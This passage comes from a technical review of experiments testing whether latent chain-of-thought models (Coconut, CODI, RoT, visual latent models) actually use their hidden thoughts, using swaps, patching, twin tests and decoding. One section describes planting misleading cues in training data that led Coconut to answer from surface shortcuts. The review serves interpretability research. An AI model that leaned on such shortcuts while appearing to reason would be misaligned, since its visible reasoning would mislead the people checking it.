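Cui and colleagues also looked at which earlier tokens the model attended to most while it generated its answer. In a ProsQA example, the top ten were all in the question, whereas in an arithmetic example most were latent thoughts. These are single examples, and attention to a position doesn't show that the model used the information there, but they fit the noise results.

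### The choice of replacement can decide the result

Smaller disturbances can also give misleading results. Kshirsagar's chess model did just as well when Kshirsagar replaced its thoughts with a fixed vector or noise of matched size. It made slightly fewer legal moves when he removed the thoughts, with or without padding to restore the original length, and a larger test on 1,000 chess positions confirmed the small loss. But filling the thought positions with exact zeros cut legal moves to 9%, and to 1% in the model from before reinforcement learning.

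Neither zeros nor a fixed vector contains information about the chessboard, so the collapse must come from how the network reacts to zeros rather than from the loss of the thoughts' content. One likely reason is that these networks rescale each vector to a standard length before using it. A vector of zeros has no direction to preserve, so it may lead to internal states unlike any from training.

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, mostly reasons in text but can write a marker that starts a short block of latent steps. The main test used only problems where the model had taken latent steps and answered correctly, so the model's normal accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 33.3% when zeros replaced the latent state, to 81.0% when the latent step was skipped, and to 90.5% when a random vector of the same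 length replaced the state.

The paper concludes that the latent step performs causally important computation. But a random vector contains no information about the problem, and the model still got nine in ten answers right when one replaced the latent state. The latent state therefore looks essential when replaced with zeros but nearly irrelevant when replaced with a random vector. The random vector is the better test of whether the content of the latent state matters, because it is closer to a normal input. It also did less harm than skipping the step, which would suggest that the extra positions help regardless of what fills them. That difference may be only two problems, though, because the percentages are consistent with a test of just 21 problems, with 14 errors for zeros, four for skipping and two for random vectors.

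### Swapping thoughts between exam questions

Replacing a latent thought with one from another problem avoids most of these difficulties. The replacement has the right length and comes from the same model, so it has no obvious signs of damage. If the model normally uses the content of its latent thoughts, a plausible but wrong one should lead to a wrong answer.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, ran this test on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. (This is a different group from the developers of Soft Thinking.) They trained the models with Coconut on ProntoQA, then gave them 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. They stored the five latent thoughts each model produced for each question, shuffled them among the questions and let the model answer. They did the same with written reasoning. The first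 two columns below give accuracy before and after the swap, and the third gives the share of answers that changed.

| Model | Written reasoning (%) | Latent reasoning (%) | Answers changed, written / latent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 52.8 / 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 73.1 / 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 62.3 / 11.4 |
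| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 74.9 / 23.1 |

(The 75.2% for Llama 2 is surprisingly high for such an old model and identical to Qwen's score, so it may be a copying error.)

Two of the models did no better than guessing among four options when their written reasoning was replaced with reasoning from another source. Replacing latent thoughts in the same way lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent thoughts are mostly placeholders and that the base model produces the answers itself.

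They are probably right about these questions, but the models could easily answer them without latent reasoning. The models had learned to produce latent thoughts on problems about made-up categories such as wumpuses, and then had to answer questions about law and physics. Their training hadn't given the thoughts a role in recalling facts. Swapping latent thoughts between two arithmetic problems, in a model trained on arithmetic, would better test whether the thoughts can matter.

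The third column also shows that the swaps had some effect. On Llama 3, nearly 18% of the answers changed while accuracy stayed the same, so about as many must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The swapped thoughts may have changed the answer on questions where the model was unsure. Some of the changes may also come from the scoring, because the latent models often ignored the required answer format and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to work out which option each response meant.

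*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that would help here. It pairs each swap with a sham swap, which puts the model's own latent states back in the same positions, so any change in the answers under the sham is due to the procedure itself. It also swaps in vectors from an unrelated image to measure how much a swap disturbs the model in general.

### Pictures of written solutions

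Models that learn to reason in compressed images of text separate interface from content most clearly. One of them, Render-of-Thought (RoT), renders a written solution as an image. An image encoder converts the image into vectors, and RoT trains a language model to produce similar vectors from the question alone. At test time, the model generates 32 of these vectors and then answers.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested three methods on 300 GSM8K test problems: RoT, DLR, which picks its latent states from a finite set of codes, and their own method, CALR. All three used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which handles images and text, as the base model. They replaced each problem's latents with those from another problem, with one fixed sequence used for every problem, or with random vectors of the same length as the real ones.

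| What the answering stage received | RoT (%) | DLR (%) | CALR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the model's own latents | 43.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
| Another problem's latents | 42.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| A constant | 43.0 | 53.0 | 1.1 |
| Random vectors | 1.0 | 52.0 | 1.7 |
| No latents | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.8 |
| The model's own latents, no question | 2.0 | 1.0 | 61.9 |

Wei and colleagues found that RoT needs vectors that look like its usual latents, but it doesn't matter which problem they come from. Removing the latents caused a 42-point drop. That drop alone doesn't show that the model reasons in them, because it does just as well with the same 32 vectors for every problem. When it received another problem's latents, 98% of its answers stayed exactly the same. Without the question, the model gets almost nothing right, so the latents don't carry the answer.

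RoT's 1% without latents is also far below the 26.2% that the same base model scored on the full test set when trained to answer directly. Without its latents, RoT evidently lacks its cue for answering or receives an input it never learned to handle. With them, it scored 37.8% on the full set, 11.6 points better than direct answering. Since a constant works as well as the real vectors, that advantage must come from something available on every problem, such as the 32 extra positions or what the model learned from the worked solutions, rather than from problem-specific content in the vectors.

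DLR is a clear case of bypassing. Its score falls by at most two points under any change to its latents, but removing the question eliminates almost all of it.

CALR is useful mainly for showing that the swap test detects dependence on latent content when a model has it. CALR's training includes a reader that must recover the answer from the latents without access to the question, which forces the latents to carry the answer. The same swap that did not hurt RoT cut CALR's accuracy to 1.4% and left only 1.3% of its answers unchanged. Removing the question lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points.

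Wei and colleagues were comparing their own method with its competitors, and they used their own reproduction of DLR. But they used the RoT model that its developers released, and the gap between 1% and 42% is far too large to be sampling error on 300 problems.

### Models that reason in images

Other models use latent vectors to represent visual information. Given a photograph and a question about a small detail, such a model produces a few vectors meant to represent the relevant part of the image, then continues in text. Training supplies a target for these vectors, usually an encoding of the photograph cropped to that part.

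In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models: LVR, Monet, ILVR and their own LanteRn. They replaced the latents with zeros, noise, or vectors made from a crop of an unrelated image, or skipped them. The unrelated crop is the fairest of these tests because it looks like a normal input. They also ran an oracle test, giving the model the correct target vectors in place of its own. The table shows accuracy on VisCoT, a set of image questions with the relevant regions marked. SFT means supervised training only, and RL means supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

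| Latents | ILVR (%) | LVR (%) | LanteRn SFT (%) | LanteRn RL (%) | Monet SFT (%) | Monet RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| Unrelated crop | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| Skipped | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |
| Correct targets (oracle) | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |

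The unrelated crop never lowered the score by more than two points. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, LVR scored higher with its latents replaced by zeros (76%) than with the original latents (68%).

Viveiros and colleagues judge each model by whether its own latents beat every replacement. Across three benchmarks, none of the 18 comparisons met that standard at the 5% level. The standard is sound, because if even one uninformative replacement keeps accuracy intact, the model didn't need the content of its latents. But it is also demanding, and two of the benchmarks had only 265 and 191 questions, too few to detect a small benefit. The result on VisCoT, which had 3,000 questions, is more convincing.

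*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports much the same result with gentler noise that matches the mean and spread of the real latents. Completely replacing the latents with this noise barely changed the answers.

Monet is a second example of a model that needs the interface but not the content. On GQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the supervised version scored 70.2% with its own latents and 69.8% with an unrelated crop in their place. Replacing the latents with noise or zeros, or skipping them, lowered the score to between 33% and 42%. ILVR produced latents for only 1.1% of the GQA questions, so its score of 83.9% under every condition means very little.

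The oracle test checks whether the models might use good latents but produce poor ones. If so, giving them the correct latents should have helped a lot, but it added at most four points, and LVR did better with its latents skipped than with the correct ones. The likely reason is that a crop contains nothing that isn't already in the photograph, so a model can learn the task without using the crop. When Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn with meaningless placeholders instead of crops, it scored 79%, the same as the version that had the correct crops in both training and testing.

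They then changed the training data to make the latents useful. In one version, they blacked out the relevant region of each photograph, so only the latents contained it. LanteRn got 75% with the correct latents and 59% to 61% when they were replaced. In another version, the model saw a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and had to pick out a different shape turned the same way. It got 86% with the correct latents and about 25% with zeros or noise, which is chance for four options.

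These experiments show that a model of this kind can use the content of its latents when doing so helps. The Tetris result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the helper image appears to show the rotated shape, which is the correct option. With latents it generated itself, the model scored only 33%, no better than the 34% of a version with placeholders. Those latents were nearly identical across puzzles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. So a model can depend on the content of its latents and still fail to generate useful ones.

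### Planting misleading cues

If a model doesn't get its answers from the latent thoughts, it must get them from elsewhere, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether Coconut would learn a surface cue. They planted one in the training data, then removed or reversed it in the test. They used Llama 3 8B for both experiments.

The first cue was the position of the right answer. They rearranged the MMLU training questions so that the correct option was C about 75% of the time, then tested the model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original questions. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, so the model seems to have favoured C mainly when it had no better basis for choosing, which is sensible given its training data.

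The second cue did more damage. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. For each training question, GPT-4o wrote a passage of at least 400 words about the answer, without revealing that it was the answer. If the answer were "violin", for example, the model would read a long description of violins before the question. It could then do well by naming the passage's subject.

| Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
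|---|---|---|
| About the correct answer | slightly above 60% | nearly 100% |
| None | slightly above 60% | 13% |
| About a wrong answer | slightly above 60% | nearly 0% |

The model trained with passages had almost stopped answering the question. Good accuracy on data with the same cue would have hidden this. The experiment shows that Coconut training doesn't protect a model from shortcuts.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that latent reasoning encourages shortcuts, based on when the model's errors changed. After the first pass through the training data, when the model still wrote out all its reasoning, about 20% of its errors on the misleading passages were the planted wrong answer. After the second pass, when it was also using latent thoughts, the figure was nearly 100%.

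But the second pass also doubled the model's practice with a cue that was always right. On the schedule that Zhang and colleagues describe, that pass replaced only the first written step with a latent thought, so most of the reasoning should still have been in words when the model came to rely on the shortcut. They didn't train a model on the same passages with written reasoning throughout, so we can't tell from the result whether latent thoughts made the model more likely to rely on the shortcut.

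The experiment also doesn't show how the cue affects the answer. The model might take the subject directly from the passage when it answers, or the latent thoughts might encode the subject and influence the answer that way. Swapping the latent thoughts between two questions with different passages would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the model still named the subject of the passage in its prompt, the cue wouldn't depend on the thoughts. If it named the other passage's subject instead, the thoughts would be carrying the cue.

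## Changing latent thoughts to see whether the answer follows

Replacing latent thoughts can lower accuracy just by disrupting the model, as very large noise seems to have done. A predicted change of answer is much stronger evidence that the content of the thoughts matters. If the new thoughts should lead to 19 and the model switches from 21 to 19, their content almost certainly affected the answer, because disruption alone would rarely produce that number.

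### Two problems that differ in one number

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* gives a simple example. Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age. How old will he be in three years? The solution is 9 × 2 = 18, then 18 + 3 = 21. In a twin problem, Ann is 8, so the solution is 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 + 3 = 19. The experimenter runs the model on the twin, saves its latent thoughts, and substitutes them for the model's own thoughts on the original problem. The correct answer to the question is still 21, but the substituted thoughts lead to 19.

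| Hypothesis | Expected answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 21 | The answer comes from the question |
| Interface only | 21 | Any familiar vectors will do |
| One token in disguise | 19 | The thoughts act like the tokens 16 and 19 |
| Step-by-step calculation in vectors | 19 | The thoughts carry the twin's results |
| Superposition | 19 | The thoughts carry the twin's candidates |

The test shows whether a model uses the content of its thoughts, but it can't distinguish between the last three hypotheses. An answer of 19 also doesn't prove that the model calculated anything with the thoughts, because the last thought may already contain 19 and the model may just copy it. A stricter version would replace only the thought that carries 18 with one that carries 16, then let the model produce the rest. A model that still reached 19 would probably have added the 3 itself.

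Any other answer is ambiguous. The model may have got the twin wrong in the first place, it may have mixed numbers from both problems, or the transplant may have disrupted it.

### The twin test

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* applies this test to 824 pairs based on GSM8K, using Llama-3.2-1B models. Each twin changes a number that occurs once in the question and is used in only one step. The new number and the new answer never appear in the original solution, which makes accidental matches less likely.

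The table includes PCCoT, which refines a block of 24 latent vectors together over three rounds, and two versions of FLaRe. "Clean pairs" are pairs in which the model solves both problems correctly without intervention.

| Model | Original answer (%) | Neither (%) | Twin's answer (%) | Twin's answer on clean pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 0.2 | 2.5 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| Coconut | 29.5 | 63.2 | 7.3 | 19.2 |
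| PCCoT | 20.8 | 51.6 | 27.7 | 62.3 |
| CODI | 19.8 | 48.4 | 31.8 | 68.4 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 15.0 | 47.7 | 37.3 | 76.1 |
| FLaRe, first stage | 8.7 | 51.6 | 39.7 | 91.4 |

The comparison across all pairs puts the latent models at a disadvantage, because the written-reasoning model received correct steps for every twin, while the latent models received their own thoughts, which were often wrong. The clean pairs in the last column are a better comparison. CODI gave the twin's answer on about two-thirds of them, which is good evidence that the content of its thoughts often determines its answers on arithmetic.

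Coconut did so on only a fifth. With the twin's thoughts in place, it still gave the original answer on 29.5% of all pairs, not far below its usual GSM8K accuracy of 36.0%. But a Llama Coconut model that Aswal and colleagues trained lost 21 points on arithmetic without its thoughts. These were different copies of the model, but together the results suggest that Coconut on Llama depends more on having something in the latent positions than on having the right content there.

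FLaRe shows that removing or averaging a model's thoughts can understate how much its answers depend on them. After its first training stage, it scored 55.3% with its own thoughts, 47.4% with an average thought and 40.6% with none. It scored only 5.9% with another question's thoughts, so a plausible wrong thought usually overrode the question. After a second stage of training on its own successful attempts, its normal accuracy rose to 59.1%. It also depended less on its thoughts, scoring 21.6% with another question's thoughts and following the twin less often.

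FLaRe learns to generate compressed versions of complete written solutions, including the final result, so some of its high score may come from reading out a finished answer.

In the same experiment, logit-lens readings of the thoughts were a poor guide to whether either model's answer followed the twin, on pairs where the change affected an intermediate value. For Coconut, the lens found the twin's values on 45% of these pairs, but the answer followed the twin on only 9%. For CODI, the lens found the twin's values on 25%, and the answer followed the twin on 40%.

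### Keys, values and hidden states

A latent thought can affect the answer through both the hidden state that the model feeds back as its next input and the cache, where each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every position. At later positions, the model uses the keys to compute an attention weight for each earlier position, then uses those weights to average the values.

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) tested which of these carries the effect in *SCIT*, short for Suffix Cache Interchange Test. The suffix is the last part of the cache, which the latent thoughts write. In their example, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13 in total. In a second problem, 11 red balls remain, which would make 19 with Alice's 8 blue balls. They copy part of the model's internal state from the second problem into its run on the first and check whether 19 becomes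 the most probable of four candidate answers. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

On a GPT-2 model trained with CODI, copying only the values produced the predicted answer almost every time. Copying only the keys or only the hidden state had much less effect. The effect of the values came mainly from layers 8 and 9 of the model's 12 layers (counting from 0), which gave the predicted answer in 87.5% to 90.8% of cases, compared with less than 3% for layers 10 and 11. The information was spread over several positions. Copying the last cache position alone gave the predicted answer in 20.3% of cases, while copying the last three or more gave it in at least 98.4%.

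Ding and colleagues also used source problems that had the same final answer but different intermediate numbers. These had much less effect, although they should have worked equally well if the model were just copying a finished answer. This control addresses a weakness of the twin test.

Finally, they replaced the model's late-layer values with those from a random problem of the same type, and the original answer remained the most probable candidate in only 21.1% of cases. So copied values could change the answer in the predicted way, and the model also needed its own values to keep the original answer. Copying values into a GPT-2 model trained in the style of SIM-CoT gave similar results, but after the random replacement its original answer remained the most probable candidate in 60.6% of cases.

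These patches combine keys from one problem with values from another, which never happens in an ordinary run. Ding and colleagues therefore conclude only that the values can carry the calculation, not that the keys do nothing. In a small pilot where runs could stop after different numbers of steps, copying both the cache and the hidden state worked in 47 of 48 cases. Copying only the latent part of the cache worked in 27, and copying only the hidden state worked in 14, so the hidden state sometimes matters too.

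The clearest result also comes from a single trained copy of the model. Ding and colleagues trained three more CODI-style models from different random starting points. All three were accurate, but copying values from layers 8 and 9 produced the predicted answer in only 4.9% to 13.8% of cases. Copying the entire latent part of the cache worked in 21% to 43%, and copying the question's part in 14% to 43%. Only copying the whole cache worked reliably, in 87% to 91% of cases. The same training method can evidently lead to different internal mechanisms.

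In models with 8 billion parameters, copying the latent part of the cache had no effect on the answers in any of the main tasks, including arithmetic. Copying the question's part changed the answer nearly every time, but this is less informative because replacing the model's record of the question is almost the same as asking a different question. Erasing the latent part after the thoughts had finished also left the answer intact, while erasing the question's part destroyed it. The model might have computed the answer before the first thought, or it might have used the question to compute it after the last one. Both count as shortcuts because the answer doesn't depend on the latent thoughts.

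The result depends on the task as well as the model's size. In one puzzle, the model had to find which badge a person holds and which room that badge opens. Copying the latent part of the cache never worked on this puzzle, even in a 1-billion-parameter model, though it worked on arithmetic at that size. Results on ProsQA and GSM8K differ in the same way when researchers remove the thoughts.

### Measuring how much a patch restores

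The tests so far count whole answers. Aswal and colleagues used a finer measure called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model normally on one problem and save its internal states. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on another problem with a different answer. This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the second run, but patch in some of the states saved from the first.

They then compared the model's predictions for each token of the answer with those in the clean run, using the KL divergence. The effect of a patch is:

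indirect effect = 1 − (divergence after patching / divergence after corruption)

An indirect effect of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean predictions, 0 means it restores nothing, and a negative value means it makes the predictions worse. For Coconut on GPT-2, the average divergence on arithmetic was 10.157 after corruption and 3.165 after patching all six thoughts, so the indirect effect is 1 − 3.165/10.157, or about 0.69.

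The published divergences for GPT-2 on arithmetic give these values:

| Model | All question positions | All six thoughts | First thought only | Sixth thought only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| CODI | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Shuffled curriculum | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Pause positions | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

For the two Coconut-type models, the thoughts restored more of the original answer than the question did. The main text describes CODI in the same way, but in these figures the question restored more. In every model with feedback, the first thought had much more effect than the sixth, probably because a change to the first can pass through all the later ones. The pause model, which has no feedback, did not show this difference.

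On ProsQA, patching the thoughts barely restored the original answer. For Coconut on GPT-2, patching all of them gave an indirect effect of 0.07, compared with 0.90 for the question. This agrees with the removal results. However, the second problem has its own names and made-up categories, so it may not contain the words in the original answer. A thought that only encoded which of two options to choose would then restore very little, even if the model relied on it. A twin test on ProsQA, with one link changed so that the other option becomes correct, would be fairer.

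The arithmetic results were also weaker on Llama. Patching all the thoughts gave about 0.20 for Coconut and 0.29 for CODI. Patching the marker just before the answer gave 0.73 for Coconut. But the top layers at that marker already predict the start of the answer, so this patch may do little more than copy the answer across.

### Turning up the most sensitive directions

Aswal and colleagues suspected that whole-vector tests might miss a small effect on ProsQA, so they looked for the directions in each thought that the model's answer is most sensitive to. For many problems, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought, which measures how a tiny change in each direction would affect the probability of the correct answer. They then used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that accounted for 95% of the gradients' total squared size.

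If B holds these directions, B Bᵀh is the part of the thought h that lies along them. The experiment rescales that part by a factor α and leaves the rest alone:

new h = h + (α − 1) B Bᵀh

Setting α to 0 removes the sensitive part, 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and 25 multiplies the sensitive part by 25. As a control, they scaled an equal number of random directions in the same way. The table shows how many of Coconut's answers changed on GPT-2.

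| Scaling factor α | ProsQA, sensitive (%) | ProsQA, random (%) | GSM8K, sensitive (%) | GSM8K, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 60.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 65.7 | 79.9 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 17.2 | 0.3 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| 100 | 34.4 | 1.2 | 85.7 | 85.4 |

On ProsQA, the sensitive directions clearly differ from random ones, because scaling them changed more answers even though it moved the thought less. There are only about 12 sensitive directions out of 768, and the part of the thought along them has 2.6% of the thought's length. Scaling that part by 25 therefore moves the thought by 24 × 0.026, or about 0.6 of its length. Twelve random directions would typically contain √(12/768), or 12.5%, of the length, so the same scaling would move the thought by about three times its length.

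Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use latent thoughts to varying degrees, and that ProsQA models don't strictly bypass them. The experiment shows that a latent thought can influence the answer, but not that it does so when the model runs normally, with a scaling factor of 1. When they removed the sensitive part completely, Coconut solved the same ProsQA problems as before, and making that part five times larger changed no answers. The effect appears only when the thought is far outside its normal range. They acknowledge this risk in their limitations, and treat such influence as necessary but insufficient evidence of a mechanism.

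Another test provides slightly better evidence for a weak effect. When they patched only the outputs of the attention layers, the ProsQA thoughts had a small effect on the predictions. This test uses states from ordinary runs, though it still mixes two problems.

On arithmetic, amplification tells us very little, because random directions change about as many answers as sensitive ones. Removal is much more informative:

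| GPT-2 model on GSM8K | Normal (%) | Sensitive part removed (%) | Random part removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Pause positions | 26.4 | 23.6 | 26.4 |
| Shuffled curriculum | 30.8 | 9.9 | 28.9 |

Coconut's sensitive part, with about 127 directions, makes up 37% of the thought's length. An equal number of random directions would typically make up about 41%, so both removals take away a similar amount. Removing the sensitive directions lowers accuracy by 26 points, while removing random ones lowers it by one point. This is strong evidence that Coconut normally uses information in the sensitive directions on arithmetic. Without them, its accuracy is close to the 7.7% it gets with no thoughts.

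Removing the sensitive directions from the shuffled-curriculum model's thoughts cut its accuracy to 9.9%, whereas removing the thoughts altogether had raised it to 39.1%. The model may do better without thoughts because it then writes out the solution. The drop in accuracy from damaging a model's thoughts is therefore a poor guide to how much the model needs them.

The average losses on arithmetic differ by degree, from 3 points for the pause model to 26 for Coconut, but averages can hide an all-or-nothing pattern across problems. An indirect effect of 0.69 could mean that every answer depends partly on the thoughts, or that some answers depend on them completely and others hardly at all. Reporting the effect for each problem would show which is true.

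### Do thoughts that matter keep changing?

If a model reasons step by step in its latent thoughts, the thoughts should change from step to step. Aswal and colleagues tested this by trying to predict each thought from the ones before it. For Coconut, CODI and the pause model on ProsQA with GPT-2, copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any fitted formula. On arithmetic, Coconut's and CODI's thoughts kept changing, and a small neural network predicted them best.

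The sensitive directions followed the same pattern. Aswal and colleagues measured how much these directions overlapped between neighboring steps, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same set of directions). On ProsQA, the overlap was 0.97 for Coconut and 0.90 for CODI. On arithmetic, it was 0.51 and 0.27. The high overlap on ProsQA would be expected if the models had already found the answer and were only copying it forward.

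The pattern did not hold on Llama. Coconut's arithmetic thoughts hardly changed there, with an overlap of 0.93, even though removing them cut accuracy by 21 points. The shuffled-curriculum model's ProsQA thoughts kept changing, although removing them had no effect on accuracy. Whether the thoughts change is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a model uses them.

### Changing one thought at a time

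The first thought had a large effect in causal tracing, so some thoughts may matter more than others. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* by replacing one thought at a time with zeros and letting the model continue. They used Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, Llama-1B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

On GSM8K, zeroing one latent thought changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect varied by step and was often largest in the middle steps. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger base models were less sensitive than weaker ones.

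Zeros are a poor replacement, as Kshirsagar's chess model showed, so these rates may exaggerate how much the models depend on the content of each thought. The test also counts any change of answer, whether or not it was predicted. Comparing steps within one model is safer, although a network might react to zeros more strongly at some steps than at others.

Li and colleagues also stopped the models early to see when the correct answer first appeared. On CommonsenseQA, most of the gains came within the first few thoughts, while on GSM8K they often continued up to the sixth. A problem counts as solved once the model has been right at any step, even if it later switches to a wrong answer, so the curves can only rise, and they overstate how often the model would keep a correct answer.

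To see how influence spreads, Li and colleagues zeroed thought t and measured the change in the answer predictions at a later thought s:

influence(t → s) = average KL(normal predictions at s ‖ predictions at s after zeroing t)

In written reasoning, each step mostly affected the next, so the influences formed something close to a chain. In the latent models, the strongest influence often skipped several steps. In Coconut, it often went straight from an early thought to the last. CODI's influences didn't form a chain either, but they had fewer of these long jumps.

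This makes it less likely that each thought simply passes one result to the next. The model could still be doing ordinary calculation, because attention lets the last thought use results from any earlier one. In the employee problem, for example, the numbers of people with promotions and bonuses are separate results that the model needs only when it adds them. The comparison may also favor long jumps, because the models learned to answer after the last thought. Their predictions there may be more confident and may change more when an earlier thought is changed.

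Li and colleagues used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, to test when the model commits to an answer. They sampled several runs per question and kept the questions that received both answers. At each thought, they recorded the smaller of the probabilities of yes and no, which is high when both answers still have support. With the model's usual answer format, this score was low from the start, so the model already leaned strongly one way. With a different prompt, designed to probe the hidden state, the score stayed much higher and dropped only at the last thought.

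Li and colleagues describe this as early bias in the output and later commitment in the internal state. The alternative answer may remain available inside the model, or the second prompt may just give less confident predictions. A near-even split can also mean that the state contains little information about either answer. No intervention in this part of the study shows that the model later uses the alternative.

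Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about early thoughts in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They studied Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and called the early thoughts "causal hubs", meaning that a small edit to them can have a large effect on the answer. The causal tracing results for GPT-2 on arithmetic give this claim some support.

| Change to the latent thoughts | Answers changed (%) |
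|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7 |
| Turn an early thought towards an answer vector | 21.5 |
| Move an early thought along the gradient for the correct answer | 24.1 |
| Insert another problem's thoughts | 2.5 |

The two targeted edits changed more than twice as many answers as removing every thought did. So, like the 25-fold scaling on ProsQA, they show that an edited thought can affect the answer more than the original thoughts seem to when the model runs normally. Keeping the first thought prevented only about a fifth of the changes that removal caused, which is weak support for calling it a hub. The table also has no random edit of the same size for comparison.

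Chang and colleagues used similar edits to improve accuracy without retraining. On GSM8K, editing an early thought raised scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain took Coconut on Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 52.2%. Accuracy rose in every model and test they report, but the gains are small for a test of 1,319 problems. The edits may also have helped in a general way, without correcting any particular reasoning step.

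The transplant is the closest of these experiments to a twin test. Swapping in another problem's latent thoughts changed 2.5% of answers, while swapping in its written reasoning changed 95.0%. Chang and colleagues read the experiment as evidence that latent thoughts transfer a plan from one problem to another, but the small effect is evidence against that. They also report a "directional" score of 48.3% for the latent transplants, which appears to be the share that moved towards the other problem's answer. If so, the direction was no better than chance. These models seem to have answered mostly from the question, as the 8-billion-parameter models did in Ding and colleagues' tests.

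## What can be decoded from latent thoughts, and what that proves

Patching can show that a latent thought affects the answer without showing what the thought contains. Claims about the contents come mostly from decoding. The best-known claim is that Coconut searches several paths at once on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues inferred this from what the model would write if they interrupted its latent reasoning.

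### Which category would the model name next?

After one or two latent thoughts, Hao and colleagues switched GPT-2 back to text, so that it had to write the rest of the solution in words. They then measured how likely it was to name each possible next category. A made-up name can take several tokens, so the score for a category is a product:

score = p(first token) × p(second token | first token) × …

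In their example, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one thought, lempus scored highest of the four, at 0.33. After two thoughts, the candidates were the categories one link further on, and rorpus scored highest, at 0.87. Rorpus follows from grimpus, not lempus. A greedy search would have continued from lempus, so Hao and colleagues concluded that the first thought had kept several branches open and the second had extended them, as in breadth-first search.

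Across the test set, the scores were more spread out after the first thought than after the second. They also separated correct categories from incorrect ones better near the end of a chain. Hao and colleagues argue that latent reasoning helps because it postpones the choice until the options are easier to judge.

The change of leader doesn't require parallel search, though. The model can attend to the whole question each time it has to write a step, so if it had already worked out the answer, it could name rorpus after two thoughts regardless of what the first thought contained. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the model's ability to continue in words after a few latent thoughts isn't surprising, because Coconut's curriculum trains it to do so. They argue that the model wouldn't have needed any thoughts if the experimenters had made it answer at once.

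### The final answer at the first step

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the vectors directly instead of asking for a written step. At each latent position they applied the logit lens, kept only the categories in the puzzle, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. They sorted the categories into four groups: the correct next step, its wrong neighbors, the final answer, and everything else. In the puzzle about Rex, wug would be the correct next step, zug a wrong neighbor, and blicket the final answer. If the model uses superposition, the first reading should be split between wug and zug. If it calculates step by step, the first reading should be wug alone.

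On five-step problems, the final answer ranked highest throughout in the fine-tuned Coconut model. In a GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step ranked highest at first, and the final answer overtook it only at the end.

The written model shows that the probe can detect step-by-step reasoning, but it's an easy case because the lens picks up what a model is about to write, and this model is about to write the next category. In a latent model, the lens could miss the next step. The rescaling also hides the categories' total probability. In examples from Aswal and colleagues, the top token at every latent position on ProsQA was the marker that precedes the answer. So the probe is good evidence that the answer is available early, as the removal tests also suggest, but weaker evidence that the thoughts contain nothing else.

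Dilgren and Wiegreffe think that the leading candidate in Hao and colleagues' scores was the final answer. That can't be quite right, because the scores covered only categories one or two links from the start, and the shortest correct path in ProsQA has at least three. More likely, the results differ because one probe measured what the model would write if it had to write out its reasoning, while the other measured what its vectors resemble. A model that finds the answer while processing the question could produce both results without searching in its latent thoughts.

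### The same pattern without feedback

If feedback from one thought to the next drives the search, a model without feedback shouldn't show the pattern. Aswal and colleagues repeated the scoring on the whole ProsQA test set, starting the written step with the word "Every". They also scored the pause model and the model with the shuffled curriculum.

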